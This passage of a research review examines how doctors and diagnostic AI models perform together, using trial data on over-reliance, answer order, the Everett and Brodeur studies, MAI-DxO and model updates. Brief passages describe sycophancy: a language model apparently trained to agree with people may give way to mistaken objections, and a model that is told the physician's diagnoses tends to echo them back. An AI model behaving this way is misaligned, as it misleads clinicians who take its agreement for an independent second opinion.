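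Clinicians can also trust a model too little after seeing it fail. In their review, Strong and colleagues found studies in which trust collapsed after clinicians saw errors, even though the model was still performing within the expected range.

The same people can trust a model too little at one time and too much at another. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants judged whether 40 recorded heart sounds were normal, with advice from a model that gradually failed. The model was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. When it was 90% accurate, participants scored 81%, so they would have done better by always following it. When it was always wrong, they scored 58%, worse than people did unaided.

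Most participants did not notice when the model went from nearly always right to always wrong. The researchers had told them at the start that it was 96% accurate. Their average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03. After the experiment, only 12.5% mentioned that the model had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes.

### Does it help to answer first?

The most popular remedy for over-reliance is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the model's. This requires them to examine the case properly and gives them an opinion of their own to compare with the advice. Schlicker and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning half of their participants to classify each heart sound before seeing the advice.

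Answering before seeing the model's advice did not improve people's accuracy overall. On the last ten sounds, where the model was always wrong, those who answered first scored 52% and those who saw the advice first scored 65%. The first group's unaided answers did not get significantly worse during the experiment, so they were changing right answers to wrong ones after seeing the advice. Their confidence in their unaided answers still fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate model began to doubt themselves instead of the model.

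Each group in the experiment had only 24 people, more than a third of all participants were final-year medical students, and few real models go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sound and its visual display as an extra clue that something was wrong, and the mismatch itself may have confused people. The 13-point difference in that block is therefore weak evidence that answering first is harmful. However, the researchers designed the study to find a benefit from answering first, and they did not find one.

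Results with language models are similar. In a trial at Stanford and Microsoft that Bihorac describes, 70 physicians scored 82% when they gave their opinion first and 85% when the model answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. The order did affect the model's answers. When it was given the physician's three diagnoses, its own answer contained all three in 48% of the exchanges examined, compared with 3% when it answered first. A physician who tells the model what she suspects and gets the same diagnoses back may mistake this for a second opinion. To get an independent one, she has to write down her diagnosis without showing it to the model.

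Answering before seeing the model's advice may also encourage the opposite mistake, which is rejecting advice that is right. All seven of Campagner and colleagues' tasks used this order, and in five of them clinicians kept more than half of their wrong answers when the model had the right one. Someone who has just committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to give it up. But none of the studies had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so it is equally possible that these clinicians treat advice this way whatever the order.

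### Confidence figures and explanations

According to RSNA, Dratsch has proposed showing radiologists the model's probability for each possible answer. Schlicker and colleagues also recommend indicators of uncertainty. Neither experiment tested such a display. Whether it could work depends first on the model, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. It is highly confident in 800 of the 1,000, where it is right 97.5% of the time, and unsure in the other 200, where it is right 60% of the time. If a clinician who is right in 75% of the unsure cases decides those herself and leaves the rest to the model, together they get 930 cases right. Now suppose the model is right 90% of the time in both groups, so its confidence doesn't indicate whether it is right. If she still decides the 200 unsure cases with 75% accuracy, the total falls to 870.

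In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when wrong as when right. A hospital would have to check whether this is true of its own model before showing clinicians any confidence figures. Clinicians cannot use a single average, such as the 96% in the heart-sound study, to decide which answers to doubt. In that study, the figure may even have made people slower to notice the failure.

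Explanations have a mixed record. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one of the more careful tests, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right in 82.5% of cases unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map of the parts of the scan that had influenced the model. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and it could have come from practice because the neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence.

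Explanations can help only if clinicians use them to distinguish good advice from bad. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, a clinician had to see the heat map's coloured patch over the bones, realise for herself that bone density has no bearing on the diagnosis, and then discount a plausible-looking prediction. Campagner and colleagues cite a growing literature on the risk that explanations increase deference because they are persuasive. They suggest using explanations to show how reliable a particular answer is, or to offer alternative diagnoses. The bird experiments provide some support for the second idea. Examples of other likely species helped people reject wrong labels, though people also rejected more correct ones.

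Another approach is to give explanations that clinicians can check against the image. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a 2026 experiment, tracked people's eyes as they looked for fluid around the lungs on X-rays, with 18 correct recommendations and six incorrect ones. It found that verifiable explanations supported checking of the visual evidence. However, looking at the right place does not guarantee the right answer. Each X-ray also came with the same recommendation every time, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of wrong advice from that of a difficult image.

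### Training and feedback

All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken the same 20-hour course, so the trial cannot show whether the course reduced the harm. It does show that the harm was still large after the training. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports no measurable benefit from a shorter intervention at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan. Ten physicians who did an exercise in judging when to trust the system diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for ten who did not.

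The physicians in the exercise judged the system's reliability correctly in 61.5% of cases. They reached the right diagnosis in 54.5% of those cases and in 20.8% of the rest. Better-calibrated trust may lead to better diagnosis, but the reverse may also be true, because a physician who already knows what is wrong with the patient can easily tell whether the system is right.

Clinicians may need practice with a particular model's strengths and failures rather than general courses on AI. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of physicians reading chest X-rays, proposed a set of practice cases chosen to show both, though the idea still needs a proper test. Someone who has seen a model miss small fractures ten times has a specific reason to look again when it labels a wrist normal. Such training fits the counts from the seven tasks, which show that clinicians need to choose better when to override the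 model, not to trust it more or less overall.

Clinicians learn from practice with a model only if they find out when it was wrong, and even that may not be enough. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments in which 223 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI system had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The classification was worthless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

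In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered either way. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
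| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians believed the labels in both experiments, and in the second they also believed that a useless drug worked. In the first experiment, their attitudes to AI made no significant difference.

The physicians' own decisions partly explain this. In the first experiment, they followed the label and left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients fare without the drug, which would have been evidence against the label. Similarly, a doctor who accepts a model's "benign" diagnosis and orders no biopsy may not find out for years that it was wrong. But the physicians' decisions can't fully explain the result, because in the second experiment they left about 19 "low sensitivity"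 patients untreated and saw most of them recover, yet still rated the drug at 47.

The task was artificial and concerned treatment, not diagnosis. The physicians had no patient history and no information about how the system worked, so the label was their only clue. Vinas and colleagues accept that physicians might have weighed the evidence more seriously if they had known the system was experimental. But the physicians saw 60 consecutive patients, each with an immediate, unambiguous outcome, which is much better feedback than most clinics provide.

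Hospitals can notice a failing model more easily than individual doctors can, because they can pool many cases. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for this monitoring. One simple signal is how often clinicians disagree with the model. If doctors are right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are independent of the model's, they will disagree with a 90% accurate model in 26% of cases and with a 60% accurate one in 44%. Over ten cases, disagreements would rise from about three to about four, which a doctor would be unlikely to notice. Over 200 cases from a whole department, they would rise from 52 to 88, far more than chance would produce. A sudden change in the mix of patients could also raise the count, so the hospital would still have to investigate the cause. The count is reliable only if doctors record their own answer before they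 see the model's, which is a reason to ask for one even if it doesn't help the current patient.

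## Does the doctor add accuracy when the model is stronger?

A conversation with a language model is the newest form of interactive classification. The doctor describes a patient and the model suggests diagnoses. She can then add a fact, ask for reasons or object, and the model revises its answer. Nobody has to list the concepts in advance, so she can mention any sign she recognises.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) records one such objection. The model had described a patient as feverish. A doctor pointed out that the case description did not mention a fever, and the model agreed, because the patient's temperature was 99.6°F and a fever starts at 100.4°F (38°C). With a concept bottleneck model, the doctor could have made the same correction by switching "fever" off, and the model would have recomputed its answer with fixed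 weights. A language model's training, however, may have rewarded it for agreeing with people, so it may give way to a mistaken objection just as readily.

Doctors do not yet use AI mainly for diagnosis. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* cites a March survey by the American Medical Association in which 17% of physicians who used AI used it to help with diagnoses, while 39% used it to summarise research or standards of care. The evidence on doctors' conversations with AI about diagnosis therefore comes from trials with written cases.

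### Giving doctors a chatbot

In the best-known early trial, from 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested 50 generalist physicians on six written cases. Some had access to GPT-4 and the others had only conventional resources, such as internet searches. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024).

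The doctors would have scored far higher by copying the model's answers. One proposed explanation is that they lacked practice in questioning the model, since 32% had never used generative AI.

Graders awarded up to 19 points per case: four for the final diagnosis and next steps, and 15 for plausible alternative diagnoses and the evidence for and against each. The scores are therefore not the share of patients whom the doctors diagnosed correctly. A language model writes out such evidence in seconds, while a doctor in a hurry may leave some out even if she knows the diagnosis. So the 16-percentage-point gap may overstate how much better the model was at identifying the disease.

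### Two opinions and a synthesis

Everett and colleagues kept the same cases and scoring scheme but changed how the doctor and GPT-4 interacted. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and comment on every diagnosis that either had proposed. The doctor could then question GPT-4 before submitting a final answer.

Seventy American physicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025, nearly all of them in internal medicine and more than half still in training. Each had an hour for up to six cases. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two orders:

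- Doctor first. The doctor answered with conventional resources, then entered the case and her answers into the system. She saw the model's analysis and the synthesis, and either revised her answers or kept them.
- Model first. The doctor entered the case and saw the model's analysis before writing her own. The synthesis was optional.

| | Cases | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 146 | 75% |
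| Doctor first, then model | 146 | 82% |
| Model first, then doctor | 108 | 85% |
| Model alone | 30 | 87% |

In both orders, doctors assisted by the model outperformed unassisted doctors but not the model alone, which is augmentation without complementarity. The model's lead over the assisted doctors was too small to distinguish from chance, so the trial does not establish whether adding the doctors lowered accuracy by a few points or not at all.

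The overall difference between the two orders could also be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points or more. On the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (p = 0.026). Everett and colleagues suspect that the model is more persuasive before a doctor has committed to an answer. If so, the advantage depends on the model usually being right, and showing a weaker model's analysis first would do more harm.

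In the doctor-first group, consulting the model improved the score for these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Nearly all participants (96% to 97%) said the model's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. A rise in confidence was therefore not evidence that a particular answer had improved.

The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctor-first group, not from a separate group without a model. These doctors later looked at each case again, and a second look might have raised their scores a little even without advice. The model's score is also uncertain, because it comes from five responses to each of six cases and because graders counted the first three of its seven suggested next steps, although the model had not ranked them.

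The trial cannot show whether the synthesis and the conversation added anything to a plain list of the model's diagnoses, because no group saw only that list. In the doctor-first group, 14 of 43 doctors typed nothing beyond the required case and answers, about the same share as the people who never edited a concept in the sparrow experiment. All 14 still changed an answer after reading the model's analysis. In the model-first group, only 3 of 27 doctors typed nothing more than required. The system also failed to display the synthesis in a tenth of the doctor-first cases.

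Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement over the 2024 trial, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but the participants also differed. Only 8% were new to generative AI, compared with 32% a year earlier. Participants also had to enter every case into the system, whereas the earlier group had access to a chatbot but didn't have to use it.

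### When doctors' suggestions helped the model

Lam and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Digital Health*) examined whether language models help physicians diagnose and whether physicians help the models. They gave five language models 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, and OpenAI's o1 did best. Resident physicians listed their own diagnoses, and their lists became more accurate when they revised them after seeing o1's ranked list. The researchers also gave the physicians' lists to the models.

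When given the pooled lists of several physicians, the models more often ranked the correct diagnosis first and more often included it somewhere in their lists. A single physician's list sometimes improved the result and sometimes made it worse. The pooled result is better evidence for complementarity than either GPT-4 trial, because the human contribution raised the accuracy of the models themselves. But it required several doctors per case, which a hospital can rarely spare, and the gain may come partly from having more candidate diagnoses. Other language models could supply those at lower cost.

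The result agrees with Zöller and colleagues' study of merged diagnoses, in which physicians often named diseases that the models had missed. In both studies, the physicians formed their opinions before seeing any model output, so their opinions were independent of it.

### The model alone in the emergency department

Brodeur and colleagues, led from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, released their study in December 2024 and published it in *Science* in April 2026. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview on several sets of written cases and its successor, o1, on the records of 79 emergency patients at Beth Israel. Two attending physicians and o1 each listed likely diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told which came from o1, and they could rarely tell.

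The table gives the share of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | Model | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model did best at every stage, and its lead was largest when the least information was available. At triage it was right for nine more patients than the better physician, but by admission for only three more. According to Human Progress, the published version has similar figures for early cases, about 67% for the model and 50% to 55% for physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) describes a case in which the model correctly suspected from the records that a patient's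 history of lupus, which can inflame the heart, explained the current illness.

"Model alone" is a slightly misleading label here. The model read records written by nurses and doctors, who had already chosen which questions to ask and which findings to write down. By the second stage, these records included the emergency doctor's assessment. The study compares second opinions on the same record, and epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) accordingly recommends using such models as an adjunct until prospective studies confirm the results.

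On the six cases from the 2024 trial, o1-preview scored a median of 97%. Its estimated lead over doctors with conventional resources was 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 41. Six cases are too few to conclude much from, however many doctors answer them, and the conclusions from the GPT-4 trials are based on the same six.

Five further cases tested decisions about what to do next for a patient. On these, o1-preview scored 86%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with conventional resources. GPT-4 raised physicians' scores only to about its own level. Brodeur and colleagues did not test physicians working with o1-preview, so these results don't show whether doctors using it would have matched its score.

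### A simulated panel that orders its own tests

All those cases came with the relevant findings already on the page. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) had to ask for them. The design appears in Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, who turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations:

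1. The doctor or model under test receives two or three sentences about the patient.
2. It asks questions or orders specific tests. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full case and reveals only what was requested.
3. It commits to one diagnosis. A third model grades this against the published one, using criteria that physicians wrote, and another program adds up the cost of the tests.

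MAI-DxO makes a single language model play five roles. One role keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities. Another picks the tests that best distinguish between these diseases, much as Branson and colleagues' program picked its next question about a bird. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the last checks the others' work for consistency.

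In the 2025 version, MAI-DxO used OpenAI's o3 model and reached 79.9% accuracy at an average cost of $2,397 per case. o3 alone reached 78.6% at $7,850. With that model, the five roles greatly reduced the cost but added little accuracy, although a more expensive setting raised accuracy to 85.5%. Doctors averaged 20% at $2,963. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that they were generalists working without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI.

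The version that *Science* published in October 2026 has a fairer comparison. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| | MAI-DxO | Doctors with references | Doctors without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

Textbooks and online references raised the doctors' accuracy by 14 points, so the model went from being nearly four times as accurate as they were to a little over twice as accurate. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. That result matters more for ordinary medicine, because journals choose cases for their difficulty and a generalist would normally refer such patients to specialists. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not with specialist teams.

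The simulation is careful, but its gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language, which makes it easier to question than a real patient, who may be vague, frightened or mistaken. The gatekeeper also generates plausible results for tests that the original doctors never ordered, and it has access to the final diagnosis when it does. Physicians who checked 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and judged that none gave the diagnosis away.

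The MAI-DxO results are strong evidence that a model can outperform a doctor working alone, both at choosing questions and tests and at naming the disease. No doctor worked with MAI-DxO, so the results don't show how a team would perform.

### The argument that review makes care worse

Emanuel and colleagues drew a broader conclusion in *JAMA* in August 2026. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, from Khosla Ventures, the investment firm of one of the four authors, sets out the argument. It argues that language models already rival or outperform physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. On this view, a model that is consistently better than people also does better alone than in a team with them. Human review is therefore "likely to worsen rather than improve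 AI performance", and the gap will widen as models improve and doctors lose practice.

According to epocrates' summary, o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system chose appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care physicians in 37%. These results for models working alone support the premise that models outperform doctors on such tasks, but they do not show what happens when a doctor reviews the model's work.

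The main clinical evidence for that step is the 2024 trial, in which GPT-4 scored 92% alone and physicians using it scored 76%. But those physicians wrote their own answers and could consult a chatbot, rather than reviewing a finished answer from the model, and their low score mostly reflects how little they took from the chatbot. The model-first group in Everett and colleagues' trial comes much closer to review, since those doctors read the model's complete analysis before deciding. They scored 85%, compared with the model's 87%, so any loss of accuracy from review was small.

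Emanuel and colleagues are also inconsistent about old evidence. They dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI over physicians, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the 92% and 76% figures, which come from GPT-4, a model that is several generations old. One author runs a company that operates AI clinics, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

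Their conclusion could still be right, and newer models make it more likely. A stronger model leaves fewer errors for a doctor to catch. Clinicians also don't reliably judge when to trust a model, as they have followed deliberately flawed advice and overruled good advice. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that models alone can outperform doctors using the same models, at least on complex reasoning tasks, and calls for studies in live clinical settings.

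### What written cases leave out

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte of the American Medical Association asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Many people would not, but their reluctance is not evidence about which diagnosis would be more accurate. His other point, that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, is harder to dismiss.

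In most of these trials, the case description already contains the history, examination findings and test results. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial assumed this information had already been gathered. A doctor who notices that a patient winces when she presses the abdomen has contributed to the diagnosis, but when the written case includes that finding, her contribution counts towards the model's score.

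This objection has weakened somewhat since 2024. MAI-DxO chose its own questions and tests, and the Google system took part in simulated consultations and recommended treatment. The objection still applies to physical examination and to getting reliable answers from real people. A model may also reason badly while the evidence is incomplete. According to M3 Global Research, a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* found that language models tend to settle on a diagnosis too early when several are still possible. A doctor who keeps the alternatives open could add accuracy at that stage, even if she would be less accurate than the model on a completed case.

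Hospitals have spent decades measuring whether doctors follow recommended steps, and have learned that better scores do not always mean healthier patients. Sumant Ranji, a physician writing for the University of California, San Francisco, makes this point in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

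The Kenyan result is a reason not to assume that a better diagnosis leads to a better outcome. The trial compared clinicians with and without the software but did not test the software alone, so the result is not evidence that doctors do better than models. Many illnesses in primary care clear up whatever the treatment, so even a real improvement in diagnosis might hardly change the failure rate.

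### Why reviews find one kind of gain and not the other

The reviews cover far more evidence than any of these trials, though little of it involves recent models. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields. They found that teams outperformed both the people and the model when the people were better than the model, but did worse than the model alone when the model was better. epocrates reports that this result is central to the *JAMA* argument.

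Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 clinical studies. According to their abstract, quoted in Fitton's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), medical AI can improve clinicians' performance, but teams rarely achieve full complementarity. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the model's output together than when they answered before seeing the output, and junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

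A little arithmetic shows why the two kinds of gain come apart. Suppose the doctor keeps every answer on which she and the model agree, and otherwise chooses one of their two answers. Only the cases in which exactly one of them is right can then separate the team from its members. If she chooses correctly in half of these cases, no better than tossing a coin, the team's accuracy is

team = (doctor + model) / 2

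A doctor who cannot recognise the model's errors will therefore still improve by working with a stronger model, so augmentation takes very little skill. Junior doctors also gain more, because they start further below the model. But a team with such a doctor will be less accurate than the model alone.

In the 2024 trial, the midpoint between the doctors' score and the model's was 83%, and the assisted doctors scored 76%. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the midpoint was 81%, and the two groups scored 82% and 85%. The scores are points for reasoning, not shares of correct diagnoses, so the formula applies only loosely. But it suggests that doctors in the 2024 trial used the model far too little and that those in Everett and colleagues' trial used it reasonably well.

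Doctors who do better than chance at choosing between their own answer and the model's can beat the model, but only if the model isn't too accurate. In the next table, the doctor alone is right in 75% of cases, her errors are independent of the model's, and she picks the right answer in 80% of the cases where only one of them has it.

| Model alone | Team | Gain over the doctor | Gain over the better partner |
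|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 81% | 6 points | 6 points |
| 75% | 86% | 11 points | 11 points |
| 90% | 92% | 17 points | 2 points |
| 95% | 93% | 18 points | −2 points |

The doctor's judgment is equally good in every row. As the model gets stronger, the team's gain over the doctor alone grows, but its gain over the model alone shrinks and then becomes a loss. In the last row, the model is right in 86% of the cases where the two disagree, so the doctor would do better by always siding with it than by using her own judgment, which is right in 80% of them. Vaccaro and colleagues' pattern can therefore arise even if people judge strong models just as well as weak ones. A team with a stronger model does not always do worse than the model alone, as the third row shows.

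Experiments can be slightly biased against teams because researchers usually compare the team with whichever partner scored higher in the same experiment. If the two partners are about equally good, luck helps decide which one scores higher, so the team is compared with a partner who happened to do well.

The reviews average results across different models, tasks and ways of working together, so they are a good guide to what happens on average but a poor one to what will happen at a particular hospital. A hospital needs to know how often its own doctors choose correctly when they disagree with its current model. The rate they need to reach to add accuracy changes as the model improves.

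### A trial with current models

The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft will work with Beth Israel to test MAI-DxO on patients in emergency waiting rooms. Patients are expected to interact with the system directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. This would show whether the model is more accurate than physicians with real patients. To learn whether the doctor adds accuracy, the researchers would also have to let some of the physicians see the model's assessment.

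A decisive trial could build on that study. The model would question each patient, a nurse would supply the vital signs and any examination findings it requested, and the model would record a diagnosis and a plan before any doctor saw the patient. Researchers would randomly assign doctors to one of three groups:

- doctors with conventional resources, who never see the model's answer;
- doctors who see its answer and reasons but cannot reply;
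- doctors who can add facts, object and get a revised answer.

A doctor would remain in charge of every patient's care. After about three months, a panel that did not know the source of each diagnosis would decide which were correct. Comparing the second and third groups would measure the value of conversation, which no trial of doctors with language models has yet isolated.

Recording the model's original answer for every patient also reduces the number of patients the trial needs. Suppose doctors correct the model's diagnosis for 6% of patients and change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one for 4%, a net gain of two percentage points. If the decisions were independent, about 2,000 patients would be enough to detect that gain with 80% power, because the team and the model diagnose the same people. Comparing two separate groups of patients would take about 6,400 in all, as in the proposed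 ultrasound trial. Correlation between the same doctor's decisions would raise both numbers.

Besides diagnostic accuracy, the researchers should separately count missed emergencies, unnecessary tests, treatment failures and return visits. They could compare those outcomes between the groups of doctors, but not with the model alone, since nobody would have acted on its original plan. Finding out how patients fare under the model's care would require another trial in which the model treats some of them, presumably starting with minor complaints and with a doctor ready to step in.

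The model in a study may be outdated by the time the study is published. Everett and colleagues recruited their last doctor in January 2025 and published in 2026, by which time newer models had overtaken GPT-4. Researchers could store the patients' interviews and findings and run a newer model on them within days, although it could not ask those patients new questions. To update the score for doctor and model together, they would need new decisions from doctors, because a doctor who had learned when to doubt the old model might doubt the new one when it is right.

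## Safety and responsibility in routine use

Most experiments on human-AI teams last a few hours or weeks, and the model stays the same, but a hospital may use a model for years. In that time the hospital will buy new scanners, see different patients and install software updates, and its doctors will get used to the model and do less of the work without it.

### New scanners and different patients

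A distribution shift does the most damage when the model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Suppose developers train a pneumonia model on X-rays from two hospitals. In one, 40% of patients have pneumonia, and the scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image. In the other, 5% have pneumonia and the images have no mark. The model can learn to treat the mark as evidence of pneumonia. It will still do well on new images from these two hospitals, because the mark predicts pneumonia there.

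A third hospital then buys the same scanner as the first, but only 5% of its patients have pneumonia. The model detects a shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. The correct probability is 14%, but because of the mark the model starts from 40% and reports 67%. A doctor who looks for the shadow will see that it is there, but nothing on the screen shows her that the probability is wrong.

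Distribution shift also affects models without an obvious shortcut. In the NHS test of Google's mammography model, the researchers set the cut-offs using images from 2016 and ran the model on new patients in 2023. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the model flagged 11.3% of women at one London screening service and 12.3% at another, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers changed the cut-offs, and the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

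The model still ranked women by risk about as well as before, so new cut-offs could correct much of the problem, but they cannot fix a model that ranks patients badly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model already in clinical use that had an AUC of only 0.63 in an independent test, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and nobody had detected its poor performance in routine use.

A new scanner from the same manufacturer can be enough to cause a shift. In the older NHS images, Google's model flagged 10.9% of women examined with a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those examined with an older one. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) points out that most studies of AI in screening test an algorithm at one site with one device. The results of such studies are a weak guide for a hospital with different equipment.

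The London researchers noticed the shift quickly because the model flagged too many women. In the first two weeks, it flagged about 440 of 3,678, when its rate on the older images would have produced about 240. A shift that made the model miss cancers would be much harder to notice. Roughly 29 of the 3,678 women had a cancer that screening could find. If the model's sensitivity to these cancers had fallen from 90% to 80%, it would have flagged 23 of them instead of 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

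### Updates that break learned trust

Doctors who use a model every day can learn where it is reliable. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who learns over a year that she can trust a model's advice on elderly patients. The developer then updates the model. The new version may be more accurate overall but less accurate for elderly patients.

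In a hypothetical example, a doctor sees 500 older and 500 younger patients. She follows the model for the older patients and makes her own diagnosis for the younger ones.

| | Older patients right | Younger patients right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 425 | 425 | 850 |
| Old model alone | 480 | 380 | 860 |
| Doctor with old model | 480 | 425 | 905 |
| New model alone | 420 | 490 | 910 |
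| Doctor with new model, same habit | 420 | 425 | 845 |
| Doctor with new model, reversed habit | 425 | 490 | 915 |

After the update, the model diagnoses 50 more patients correctly, but the team diagnoses 60 fewer correctly until the doctor changes her habit. A new scanner could also lower the team's accuracy, without any update, if it made the model less accurate on the cases she trusts it with.

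One way to measure this risk is to calculate how many of the old model's right answers the new one preserves:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

In the example, compatibility for older patients is at most 420/480, or 88%. Developers can raise compatibility by adding a penalty during training for new errors on cases that the old model got right. This may reduce overall accuracy, so they have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

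*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a commercial mammography model on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version was better overall, giving its top risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers found by screening, compared with 642 for the older version. However, 11 cancers lost the top score and 58 gained it. If a top score counts as a right answer, compatibility was 98%.

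The scores for the 200 interval cancers changed more. The older version gave 90 of them its top score and the newer one 89, but 24 had lost the top score and 23 others had gained it, a compatibility of only 73%. In a programme that sends only top-scoring examinations to two radiologists, as MASAI did, those 24 women would have had one reader instead of two.

Larsen and colleagues did not study how radiologists reacted to the update, so the harm to the team is an inference. A hospital could reduce the risk with little effort by running both versions on stored cases and showing its doctors the cases where the answer changed.

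Monitoring of this kind is not yet routine. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, describes current practice in radiology as often manual and reactive, relying on user complaints, occasional audits and reports of harm. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice and, according to *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), has recently increased its monitoring of them. Most hospitals buy their models and have no in-house development team.

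### Which patients benefit

When a model is less accurate for some groups of patients, the doctor may repeat its errors. But a human-AI team can also treat groups unequally when the model is equally accurate for all of them.

For a 2024 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Groh, Badri and colleagues showed photographs of skin disease on light and dark skin to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors. Without help, the dermatologists diagnosed 38% correctly and the primary care doctors 19%, and both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. Suggestions from a model designed to be equally accurate on light and dark skin raised both groups' accuracy by more than a third, but widened the gap between light and dark skin for the primary care doctors.

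A likely reason is that a suggestion helps only if the doctor accepts it. Suppose she never abandons a right answer, and the model's errors are independent of hers. If she is right in a share d of cases, the model is right in a share m, and she accepts a share a of its right suggestions when she is wrong, then

team accuracy = d + (1 − d) × m × a

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 20% of cases correctly on light skin and 16% on dark skin, while a model diagnoses 80% correctly on both. If she accepts 60% of the model's correct suggestions in cases she would otherwise get wrong, her accuracy rises to 58% on light skin and 56% on dark skin, and the gap shrinks from four points to about two. But she may be less able to recognise a correct suggestion on dark skin, because she has seen fewer examples of the disease there. If she accepts only 45% of these suggestions for patients with dark skin, her accuracy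 for them still rises, to 46%, but the gap grows to 12 points.

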